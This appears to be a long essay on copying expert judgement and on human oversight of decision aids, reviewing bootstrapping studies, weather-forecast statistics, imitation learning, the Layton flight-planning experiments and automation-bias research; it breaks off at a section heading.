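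Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and reading cues but bad at combining them. His clearest example is a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival. A system that copied the severity ratings would therefore have been of little use for predicting survival, and the better design was to have doctors record the features and a statistical model combine them.

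Dawes knew of one published study in which copying failed. Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them to identify the 30 that had gone bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their copies 72%. But this result depended on how the inputs were scaled. Some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and rebuilt the copies, 72% of the copies beat their officers. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than either the officers or their copies.

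### Storms by rule and rain by regression

Another way to copy experts is to ask them for their rules. In the 1980s, builders of expert systems tried this with weather forecasting, partly because skilled forecasters were scarce and a program could pass their knowledge on to less experienced staff. The programs applied the forecasters' stated rules about temperature, moisture and wind to the day's measurements.

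In the summer of 1989 the Forecast Systems Laboratory of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, compared six such programs in Boulder. *Shootout-89* describes a contest in forecasting severe storms over the foothills and plains of northeastern Colorado. The six included traditional expert systems, a system that reasoned by analogy, and one that grew out of the same field of judgement research as Goldberg's equations. Each day every system gave probabilities for the weather two to nine hours ahead. NOAA's description of the Shootout experiments divides days into severe, significant and nil. A day counted as significant if its worst weather was hail between a quarter and three-quarters of an inch. The researchers compared the systems with each other and with human forecasters.

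The design improves on the clinical studies because the systems made their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, and because it tested different methods of imitation on the same days. But like any contest held in one region over one summer, it can't show whether rules that suit storms on the Colorado foothills would fail over flat country or a coast. A ranking of the six programs would show which one suited that region and season, and would be much weaker evidence about copying forecasters in general.

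By then, weather services had spent more than 15 years using a method that doesn't imitate any expert. The method corrects recurring errors in physics-based weather models, which compute future weather from equations for the atmosphere. Suppose a model's temperature forecasts for clear nights in a certain valley are on average three degrees too high. A statistician can find this error by comparing several years of forecasts with thermometer readings, then subtract three degrees from later forecasts for such nights.

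Glahn and Lowry set out the general form of this in 1972 as Model Output Statistics (MOS). NOAA's *What is MOS?* explains that the method finds a statistical relationship between the weather element being predicted and the variables that a numerical model forecasts. Forecasters can then apply the relationship to each new run of the model. The inputs now also include earlier observations and facts about the location and its climate. MOS can also estimate quantities that the model doesn't compute, such as the probability of a thunderstorm.

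MOS relies largely on linear regression, as Goldberg's copies did, but its developers fit the equation to the weather that followed instead of to an expert's judgements. An equation fitted to an expert's judgements inherits the expert's systematic mistakes, while MOS corrects the weather model's systematic mistakes, provided that they keep recurring in the same way. If engineers change the weather model, its errors change and the old corrections may no longer fit.

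Dallavalle (2020), a retired supervisory meteorologist, recounts that in January 1972 a MOS forecast of the probability of rain replaced one that forecasters at the US National Meteorological Center had made by judgement. It was the first MOS product to cover the contiguous United States. Its designers built a correction for the known faults of a weather model instead of trying to reproduce what the forecasters did.

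They could do so because the actual weather is known every day. Goldberg says explicitly that copying is for situations where outcomes are missing or unreliable, such as that of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. Where good records of outcomes exist, he thinks the expert should look for new cues and better ways to combine them. That seems right, and it considerably narrows the case for statistical imitation, because a designer with plentiful outcome data has little reason to fit an equation to experts' judgements of those outcomes.

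### When a copy's own actions change what it sees

The equation's result for one of Goldberg's patients had no effect on the next patient's scores. In driving, flying and steering a ship, however, each action helps to determine the next situation. A designer can record what skilled people do in such tasks and train a machine to predict their actions, which computer scientists call imitation learning. Copying experts in these tasks creates failure modes that the experts never had.

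Suppose a machine learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly all the recordings show the car there. The machine copies them well but makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge. It has few examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift still further from anything in the recordings. A better driver makes this worse in one respect, because the recordings contain fewer recoveries to learn from.

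Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the machine makes a mistake at any one step, measured in the situations that the expert's own actions lead to. Let T be the number of steps, and count each wrong step as a cost of 1. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected excess cost over the whole task would be at most

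ε × T

If mistakes can lead to further mistakes, the guarantee weakens to

ε × T²

A machine that errs once in 1,000 steps averages 0.1 errors per 100-step task, or one error every 10 tasks.

A simple worst case shows where the square comes from. Over 100 steps, the machine has roughly a 10% chance of making at least one mistake. If it does, the first mistake comes about halfway through on average, and a machine that never recovers gets the remaining 50 or so steps wrong. That averages about five wrong steps per run, which is half the bound but around 50 times as many as if each mistake affected only one step.

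The bound is an upper limit, and actual losses may be much smaller. In many tasks small errors do little harm, as when a car drifts slightly and then returns to its lane. But testing the machine on recorded expert actions doesn't reveal whether a task is of this kind. The machine would be right 99.9% of the time either way, because the recordings contain only situations that arose while the expert was in control.

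This weakens the main argument for imitating experts, that users will find the machine's mistakes familiar. The copy resembles the expert in situations the expert has faced, but its worst failures may come in other situations, where experience of human drivers doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

Ross and Bagnell proposed two ways to reduce the problem and tested them on a racing game and a Mario game. Both train the machine over several episodes of interaction instead of on one fixed set of recordings. In later methods, the machine acts and the expert says what to do in each situation it reaches. Adding those answers to the training data teaches the machine to recover from its own mistakes. Under suitable conditions, the guaranteed limit on its error again grows roughly in proportion to T.

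The method requires an expert to be available during training. It also requires letting a half-trained machine make mistakes, which is acceptable in a racing game but not in an airliner, so in practice it may need a good simulator. Copying from fixed recordings remains common because live access to experts is expensive or impossible. Theorists still debate how much of the gap between the two approaches is unavoidable.

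The remedy combines the two design approaches. The expert still supplies the right actions, but the machine's own errors determine which situations the expert is asked about. The training data then show both how a skilled person performs the task and how that person would recover from this particular machine's mistakes.

With a decision aid, a person takes each step and can stop the drift by refusing a bad suggestion. This protection works only if the person uses it. If a flight-planning aid suggests a small route change every ten minutes and the crew accepts each one because it looks reasonable, after an hour the aircraft may have a combination of position and fuel that appears in no pilot's recorded plan. An aid that learns from one air traffic controller's past choices could have the same problem.

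### From recorded cases to users

Good results on past cases do not guarantee that people will use a system. According to Dawes, nobody had produced a clinician who was better than the formula at telling psychotic from neurotic patients. Yet a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried the formula and gave it up, on the grounds that it made obvious errors. He also knew of four universities that used an equation to select applicants, but only for a first screening, leaving the final choice to human judgement.

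The hospital staff may have had a point, although Dawes more or less puts their response down to stubbornness. He notes that people remember the striking case that broke a formula and forget the many it got right. Still, a weighted sum can fail in a way that any clinician would notice, and a clinician who overrode only those failures might do better than either the formula or their own unaided judgement. Goldberg's low average for C suggests that overriding the formula freely would not improve predictions, but it doesn't settle whether overriding it rarely, and only for glaring mistakes, would.

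Correlations also don't show how serious the mistakes are. Critics told Dawes that calling a psychotic patient neurotic may be a worse mistake than the reverse. He replied that most such decisions are about ranking, for which a correlation is a suitable measure. That answer is fair for a university with a fixed number of places, but much less convincing for storm warnings or flight routes, where one missed hazard can outweigh hundreds of slightly better choices. Karelaia and Hogarth raise a similar doubt about their own method, because it penalises errors in either direction equally.

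The cases on record are also a selected sample. The Oregon study could compare the committee with the equation only on admitted students, because the faculty never rated the others. An equation that replaced the committee would have to judge every application, including those from kinds of applicant the committee had always rejected.

The psychologists rated the patients without seeing their copies' ratings, so the study did not measure how well they would have told a copy's good advice from its bad. Researchers can measure that only by showing people advice and watching what they do.

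## Experiments with a flight-planning aid that gives bad advice

Layton and colleagues ran an experiment with the flight planner that proposed a route between two Texas storms. They gave 30 airline pilots the same four rerouting problems, and each pilot used one of three versions of the program. They recorded what the pilots looked at, what they said and which route they chose.

The program, the Flight Planning Testbed, ran on a Macintosh with two colour monitors. One showed a map with the aircraft, its possible routes, and either the current weather or the forecast for an hour later. The other listed the altitude and turbulence for each leg of a route, and the arrival time and remaining fuel for up to four routes. Smith, Layton and McCoy explain in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* that the design grew out of a study of five airline crews in a simulator.

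Ten pilots used each version. The sketching group had to draw their own routes by clicking waypoints in sequence, while the program filled in altitudes, times and fuel. The constraint group could also set the most turbulence and rain they would accept and ask the program for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic group had all of these tools, but each problem began with a suggested route already on the screen. The program generated that route with both limits set to none.

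All three versions gave pilots access to the same weather maps. The pilots came from eight airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. Each session took about three hours, half of it training, and the pilots thought aloud as they worked. The researchers then asked each pilot to evaluate the full range of possible routes, including ones the pilot had not considered, according to *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report on the project (Smith and McCoy, 1991).

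One pilot asked, "Where did this idea of the forecast come from and how reliable is it?" The route search could not take this question into account because it treated the forecast as fact.

### Two cases in which the advice was sound

In Case 1 the aircraft had just left Portland for Northbrook, near Chicago, and a solid line of thunderstorms blocked its route. The storms reached 37,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. All 30 pilots went round the north side. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the constraint and automatic groups took the program's route, which turned back towards the destination close to the storm's forecast position. Two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther north. Layton and colleagues report a probability below 0.4% that a gap this large would arise by chance.

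Layton and colleagues consider both the program's route and the more cautious ones reasonable, so Case 1 shows that a suggestion changes what pilots choose, but not that it does harm. Working without suggestions also had a small drawback, since two sketchers left the original route too late and wasted some fuel.

Case 2 shows a larger benefit. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, pilots again met a line of storms. The northern and southern detours were almost equally long, but the northern one had a tailwind and the southern one had a headwind. The southern detour was tempting because the storm there looked smaller. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind map. All ten pilots in the automatic group and nine in the constraint group went north.

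The program's result here may have been partly luck. Layton and colleagues say it searched for the shortest route, whereas Smith and McCoy say it searched for the route that used the least fuel. If it considered only distance, it ignored the wind and could easily have proposed the southern detour, which was nearly the same length as the other. Only three pilots in the constraint group looked at the winds themselves.

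### The route between the storms

In Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program's route depended on the limits it was given. If a pilot allowed light rain and light turbulence, it returned a reasonable route to the west. If the pilot allowed neither, it returned the eastern route between two severe storms. The stricter limits sounded more cautious but produced the more dangerous route, and the automatic suggestion used those same limits.

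One sketcher, three pilots in the constraint group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route. Smith and colleagues write in the summary of their longer report on the same experiment that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment".

That claim is too strong, because "four times as many" means four pilots instead of one. Neither report includes a test of this difference. If the design made no difference, the probability of a split at least as uneven as one in ten against four in ten would be about 0.3 by Fisher's exact test, so the result could easily be chance. The chi-square test that the researchers used for Cases 1 and 2 also gives about 0.3 when applied to all three groups. Four out of ten alone is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 12% to 74%.

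The count for the constraint group is also uncertain. In December 1991, with the experiment nearly complete, Smith and McCoy reported that four of ten pilots in the automatic group, one of seven sketchers and none of nine in the constraint group had chosen the eastern route. The published count for the constraint group is three of ten, and adding one more pilot can't account for the difference. The researchers may have reclassified some routes or corrected an error, but they don't explain the change. The change matters because the earlier figures suggest that a route the pilot asks for is much safer than one the system shows automatically, while the published figures show hardly any difference.

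Working without suggestions had drawbacks in Case 3 too. One sketcher routed the plane east around the entire storm system, which used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Two others made six attempts before choosing a route. Layton and colleagues point out that such difficulties could use up time when a decision is urgent.

### What the pilots compared

In Case 3, the pilots may have relied too much on the program and stopped thinking for themselves. If overreliance fully explained the result, the pilots who received suggestions should have explored fewer alternatives. The table shows how many pilots in each group of ten worked out detailed routes in more than one general direction, such as north and south of a storm.

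| Case | Sketchers | Constraint group | Automatic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3: Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4: Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Case 1 fits the explanation, but Case 3 does not, because the automatic group explored the most in Case 3 and four of its members still took the bad route.

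The record of one pilot in this group shows how that could happen. Before looking at any weather, he compared the suggested eastern route with the original one, which ran straight into the storms. Then he drew a western route and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected that route and accepted the program's. In the debriefing he said he would prefer the western route.

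Layton and colleagues attribute this choice to two habits, which they also saw in several other pilots in the automatic group. The pilots rejected an alternative because of a single fault, without weighing its merits and faults against those of the other route, a strategy psychologists call elimination by aspects. They then accepted the program's route because it was the only one left. A pilot in the constraint group, who had also received the eastern route from the program, found turbulence on his western route too, but he raised the altitude of the affected leg and flew west.

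The pilots' check was also weak because they compared the routes on forecast turbulence, and the program had already searched for a route with none. The eastern route was bound to pass, so the check gave them no new evidence about whether it was safe. When people check a machine's advice using its own data and standard, their errors overlap more with the machine's, even if the two started out with quite different weaknesses.

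Case 1 is the clearest example of how the display mattered. Sketchers drawing a northern route had to choose one leg at a time, and at one waypoint they could either continue east or turn southeast towards the destination. They zoomed in on the map to decide, saw that the southeastern leg passed close to the forecast storm, and wondered what would happen if the storm moved farther than predicted. Eighteen of the 20 pilots in the other two groups looked at the finished route on the national map and thought it was fine. Half of the automatic group never displayed the airways.

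Layton and colleagues conclude that the sketching tool led pilots to think about uncertainty because it made them look closely at where uncertainty mattered. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a later paper on decision support for pilots, describes a similar problem, in which a recommendation leads pilots to reason backward from it.

But choosing one leg at a time did not always help. The sketcher who drew the bad route in Case 3 picked the next leg at each waypoint by comparing only the nearby options. He turned away from some moderate storms south of Pueblo, Colorado, and ended up between the two severe ones farther on, without comparing the whole eastern route with a western one. The storms near Pueblo were not there yet. They appeared only on the forecast map, and he should have used the current map for that part of the flight. Several pilots made this mistake, apparently because they did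 not notice which map was on the screen.

Layton and colleagues are only partly right to reject the word "overreliance". In Case 1, most of the pilots who had a suggestion accepted it after a brief look, which is roughly what the word means. In Case 3, some pilots examined their own alternative more strictly than the program's, which is also a way of relying on the program. But a designer can't work out from the word what to change. It is more useful to say that pilots who see a finished route on a large map don't examine its closest approach to a storm, because a designer can enlarge that part of the map.

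The evidence for this mechanism comes mainly from what pilots said aloud, and a pilot who did not mention the forecast's uncertainty may still have considered it. A direct test would have been to show pilots a suggested route together with an automatic close-up of its riskiest stretch, but no version of the program did this.

Lack of knowledge does not seem to explain the choice. According to Smith and McCoy, all four pilots in the automatic group who had taken the eastern route judged it a very poor choice in the debriefing. Some may have guessed from the questions, however, that something was wrong with it.

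Before the experiment, the designers predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, and they built Case 3 to test this. They did not realise that the same prediction applied to Case 1, or that sketchers would choose more cautious routes there. Layton and colleagues admit that, like the pilots in the automatic group, they did not adequately consider the effects of uncertain weather. They conclude that designers need to work through particular scenarios in detail and watch real users, as well as make general predictions, because they can overlook a problem even when they know what kind to expect.

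### The repetition with dispatchers

Airline dispatchers plan flights from the ground and help crews change course on the way. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports a repeat of the experiment with 27 dispatchers. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) draw on all 57 participants, the 27 dispatchers and the 30 pilots. They conclude that a suggestion shown early in a person's work on a problem can change how that person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly push the person towards a poor decision.

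Adding dispatchers nearly doubled the number of participants and brought in a second profession, so the pilots' results are less likely to reflect a few unusual people. But the dispatchers used the same program in an identical experiment run by much the same researchers, so their results cannot show how people would respond to a different aid or different weather.

The word "early" also goes somewhat beyond what the three designs could test. They compared a suggestion that was present from the start, a suggestion on request, and no suggestion. None of them withheld the program's advice until the user had settled on a route. A designer would need that comparison to find out whether delaying the advice helps. It would also match the theoretical calculations more closely, because they assumed that the person reaches an answer before seeing the machine's. Pilots in the automatic group had no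 answer of their own when the program's route appeared.

### Whose judgement would an imitation copy?

The program might have avoided the bad suggestion in Case 3 if it had imitated pilots. Nine of the ten sketchers avoided the eastern route, so a program that proposed the most common human choice would not have suggested it. It would also have done no harm in Case 2, where six of the ten went north. But a program that imitated an individual pilot might have copied one of the four who went south, or the one who flew around the entire storm system.

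In Case 4, pilots flying from Albuquerque to New Orleans had to avoid a single thunderstorm near Dallas that was moving slowly northeast. Going north saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, but it broke pilots' common rule of passing upwind of a storm. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south for the extra safety, and three stayed on the original route at a higher altitude. Seven pilots in the automatic group chose the suggested northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, but the difference is too small to mean much.

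Layton and colleagues say there is no objective way to decide which of these pilots was right. They could not tell whether the pilots disagreed because of their beliefs about the weather, their attitudes to risk or their training. A designer who wanted to imitate "the expert" would have to choose one side, and the program's advice would look strange to competent pilots on the other. Layton and colleagues prefer to let users explore their own routes, even when the program makes suggestions.

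The experiment did not include a program that reasoned like a pilot, so it cannot show whether users would have noticed a more human-like mistake more often. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier, more directly relevant experiment by Lehner and Zirk, in which people bought simulated stocks with the help of an expert system. Among people who understood how the system worked, those whose own method differed from the system's did better with it than those who used the same method. The airline pilots had learned to operate the flight planner, but the reports do not mention any training in how it handled uncertain forecasts. The pilots may therefore have faced unfamiliar errors without the understanding that would have helped them compensate.

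### How far the results apply to real flights

All the pilots solved the cases in the same order. Before the program gave its bad advice in Case 3, it had made sensible suggestions in Cases 1 and 2, and nearly everyone who received them had accepted them. This may have made the pilots less careful. The order is realistic, because an aid that is usually right builds up a similar record, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the display from that of two good experiences with the program.

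The setting probably made some errors more likely and others less likely. Each pilot worked alone, whereas on a real flight a second pilot, a dispatcher and air traffic controllers also have a say. Each case ended with one decision, while a real crew could change course as the storms developed. One pilot who chose the western route in Case 3 said he might have to modify it later. But a real crew may be short of time, and nobody in the experiment had to fly the aircraft while planning.

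Layton and colleagues used real weather data for Case 3, but they selected it to expose a known flaw, so the program's one bad suggestion in four cases does not show how often it would give bad advice on real flights. To decide whether the aid is worth having, an airline would have to weigh the minutes and fuel it saves in weather like that of Case 2 against the danger it adds in weather like that of Case 3. The airline would need to know how often each kind of weather occurs and how often two storms like those in Case 3 close the gap between them, and the experiment did not measure either frequency.

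### Is it enough to keep a person in charge?

Smith, McCoy and Layton say the usual "safety valve" for a brittle system is a person who makes the final decision. This safeguard partly worked in Case 3, where six of the ten pilots in the automatic group rejected the bad suggestion. A safeguard that fails four times in ten would be poor if failure sent an aircraft into a thunderstorm, but with so few pilots the true failure rate is very uncertain.

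One response is to make people do more of the work so that they stay alert. Smith and McCoy reason that designers may fail to foresee a situation or misjudge how the program will respond to it. Designers may also knowingly build an incomplete program because a better one would cost too much, or make a mistake in writing the specification. An involved user might catch the resulting errors. But users make mistakes too, and they can examine only so many routes in the time available. The sketchers did all the route-finding themselves, and one still chose the route between the storms. Smith and McCoy therefore consider "keep the person in the loop" too vague to guide a design. They want designers to ask which situations can arise, how the program will behave in each, how different people will perform with it, and how wrong these predictions might be.

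Layton and colleagues suggest that the flight planner show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. The pilot would then have to compare the routes, and might ask, as the sketchers did in Case 1, which is better if the forecast is wrong. Layton and colleagues did not test this design, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that a suggested route is poor.

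## Experiments on whether people foresee and notice machine errors

The flight-planner experiment tested one program on four problems. Bainbridge (1983) makes a more general argument for doubting that a person in charge will catch a machine's errors. *Ironies of Automation* is mainly about factories and chemical plants under automatic control. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which includes monitoring the automatic system. Bainbridge gives two reasons why people are bad at this monitoring.

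Studies of vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor it instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The other problem is the operator's competence. A company installs the computer because it makes decisions better than the operator does. The operator can't check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which is an odd test if human judgement was too poor to make those decisions in the first place.

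Bainbridge's remedies draw on both design approaches. If operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, she argues, the computer should work at a speed they can follow and use methods and criteria they understand, even if another method is technically better. An operator who disagrees with a decision can then find the step where the disagreement began. This supports copying human reasoning. But she also argues that "automatic systems should fail obviously", rather than copy the way people's performance declines gradually under strain, which is hard to spot. An automatic controller can compensate for a fault, and so hide it, until nobody can correct it.

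*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### Watching an aid that usually works

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested the point about attention with 24 adults using a simple flight simulator. The participants had to keep a target centred with a joystick, move fuel between tanks, and supervise a program that monitored four gauges, all at the same time. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The program corrected most, and participants had ten seconds to spot each of the others.

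For one group, the program's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of these people and nine of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 40 minutes, the second group was catching more than 80% of the faults that the program missed, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. When the program stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught a smaller share of faults than the second group.

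Practice does not explain the difference, since the program left both groups the same number of faults to catch on average. Parasuraman and colleagues think that when a device always behaves the same way, people form a view of it early and then stop revising that view. Surprisingly, whether the program missed two or seven faults in ten minutes made no significant difference within the constant group. But the experiment had only 24 people spread over four arrangements, so it could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

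Participants had little attention to spare in this task. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report that when monitoring was the only job, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of how the program's reliability varied. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that complacency, or checking an automated system too little, occurs when manual tasks compete for attention. Some of this neglect may be sensible, because the experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, and every glance at the gauges took time from those tasks.

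Automation bias does not always require a heavy workload. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart trace.

### What an aid adds and what it costs

The best-known experiment on automation bias compared how people with an aid and people without one handled the same events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported it in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a target with a joystick, pressed a button as they passed each waypoint on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone.

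Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
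|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The scoring differed between rows. When the aid was silent, any response counted, even a wrong one, because it showed that the student had noticed the event. The totals imply the figure of 6.0, which suggests that students without an aid got full marks on those six events simply because they had no wrong instruction to follow.

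In the 1999 paper, students without an aid did better on the 12 events where the aid failed, but students with the aid got five more right over all 100 events. Skitka and colleagues' summary of the paper emphasises that the unaided students did better, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

By these figures, the aid prevented about 11 mistakes and caused about six. It was therefore worth using if all mistakes are equally harmful, but not if the mistakes it caused were on average more than 1.8 times as harmful as those it prevented. At the same rates, it would stop being worth using if it failed on about one event in five, although people would probably rely on it less by then.

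The aided students underrated the aid. On average they thought it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so they expected roughly three times as many misses as there were. Yet they followed an average of almost four of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Expecting mistakes, even too many, did not help them identify which instructions were wrong. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the events, made more errors of both kinds.

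### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that people follow bad advice only partly because they do not check it. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to work out the cause from readings such as tank levels and gas flows, which they opened one at a time with a mouse click.

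Forty-two of the students had an aid that diagnosed each fault. It was right 18 times in a row and then wrong once. On the ordinary faults, students with the aid reached nearly 100% correct diagnoses, compared with 91% for the 14 students who worked alone. On the last fault, 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly. By the earlier calculations, a second opinion should have been very valuable here because the aid's error hardly overlapped with human error, but many of the students no longer gave one.

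Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. The students who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings did not fit the diagnosis.

In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the students had seen. Eleven had followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but could not report them correctly, and three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much lower. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

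Professional pilots make similar memory errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots of modern airliners simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" signs they had expected but had not seen, because the signs had not been there.

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak form, in which people do not consult the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which they are aware of it but defer to the machine. They consider the strong form more troubling because it means people have handed over their judgement. In Manzey's second experiment, only one of the 11 errors was clearly of the strong form. The four students who opened every reading but did not notice the contrary evidence do not fit either form well, and forcing them to open every reading would not have helped.

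### Diagnoses and recommended actions

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane require different responses, and pilots have to tell them apart quickly. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots in simulated icing had no aid, an aid that identified where the ice was, or an aid that also recommended what to do. Pilots made considerably more correct decisions when either aid gave correct information. When the information was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

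Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended an action. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar result for military command decisions. One possible reason is that a pilot who receives only a diagnosis still has to choose a response, and may notice an inconsistency while doing so.

Manzey's first experiment did not find this difference. Six of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid gave only a diagnosis, seven when it also listed the necessary actions, and five when it carried them out itself. The groups are far too small to rule the difference out. But students in all three groups had the same diagnosis to check, and if they did not take in the readings, what the aid did after the diagnosis would matter little.

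### Guessing where an aid will fail

A user who knew where an aid was weak could save careful checking for those cases. Users usually have to infer its weaknesses from the few answers they have seen. People judge each other the same way. If a new colleague solves a hard equation, we assume she can also add up a restaurant bill. This is usually safe because human abilities tend to go together and people mostly agree about what is hard.

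The same assumption can mislead people about a machine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 98% of people who can solve the equation can also add up the bill, but only 80% of programs that can solve it can do both. Someone who judges a program as they would a person expects one wrong bill in 50 but gets one in five. They are also unlikely to notice the errors, because people rarely check a sum that seems too easy to get wrong.

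When people do notice such a mistake, they may make the opposite inference and doubt the machine on harder tasks too. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, which reports that operators trust an aid less when it fails at tasks they find easy. It is reasonable to doubt that a person who can't add up a bill can solve equations, but similar doubts about a machine may be unfair. LeGris and colleagues found only a weak relation between which puzzles were hard for people and which were hard for language models, so a model's failure on a puzzle people find easy is poor evidence that it will fail on one they find hard.

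Jovchevski and colleagues also cite research by Dietvorst and others on "algorithm aversion". People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often reject or override its advice, even when the algorithm outperforms human judgement. Unfamiliar errors can therefore do harm in two ways, because users miss the ones they did not expect and, after noticing one, reject good advice.

The best argument for copying the pattern of human mistakes seems to be that users would correctly predict roughly where such an aid would fail, even if they could not correct its errors.

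### How trust and checking change after a failure

In Manzey's second experiment, half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the others saw only correct diagnoses until the end. The early failure sharply reduced trust, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore it.

Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept checking this thoroughly even after their trust had recovered. When the aid failed at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. These counts are small. If the early failure had no effect, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of just under 5% by Fisher's exact test. But earlier experiments by Manzey's group had results in the same direction.

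Users' stated trust in an aid is therefore a poor measure of how carefully they check it. A longer run of correct advice also does not necessarily make people less careful. Among the students who had never seen a failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and only three of 22 did so after 20. Manzey and colleagues had expected the opposite, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend in either direction.

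Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The drop in trust suggests that she was right about this effect. But one failure during training seems to improve checking while reducing trust much less than repeated failures on the job would.

### Warnings, instructions and a second person

Skitka's NASA report also describes a test of simpler remedies. The test used the same simulator and 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. Every crew had an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Some crews learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also heard about the two errors people make with such aids and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

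On average the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and none of the remedies changed this significantly. They followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and here only the training made a difference:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 |
| Also told about the typical errors | 2.59 |

Even the best-trained crews followed more than two of every six wrong instructions. Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen reminder had a reliable effect on its own. Adding a second person did not help either, but the experimenters had given that student 75 multiplication problems to solve during the flights. The result shows that an extra person who is busy with something else is not much of a safeguard, but it was not a fair test of a co-pilot.

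Telling people that they are responsible does not seem to work either. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some of their pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring in which reminding users that the final decision was theirs did not help. It did help to show them ratings on several separate factors instead of one overall score, which gives users very little to disagree with.

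Pilots who said they felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But this is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

### When people do catch errors

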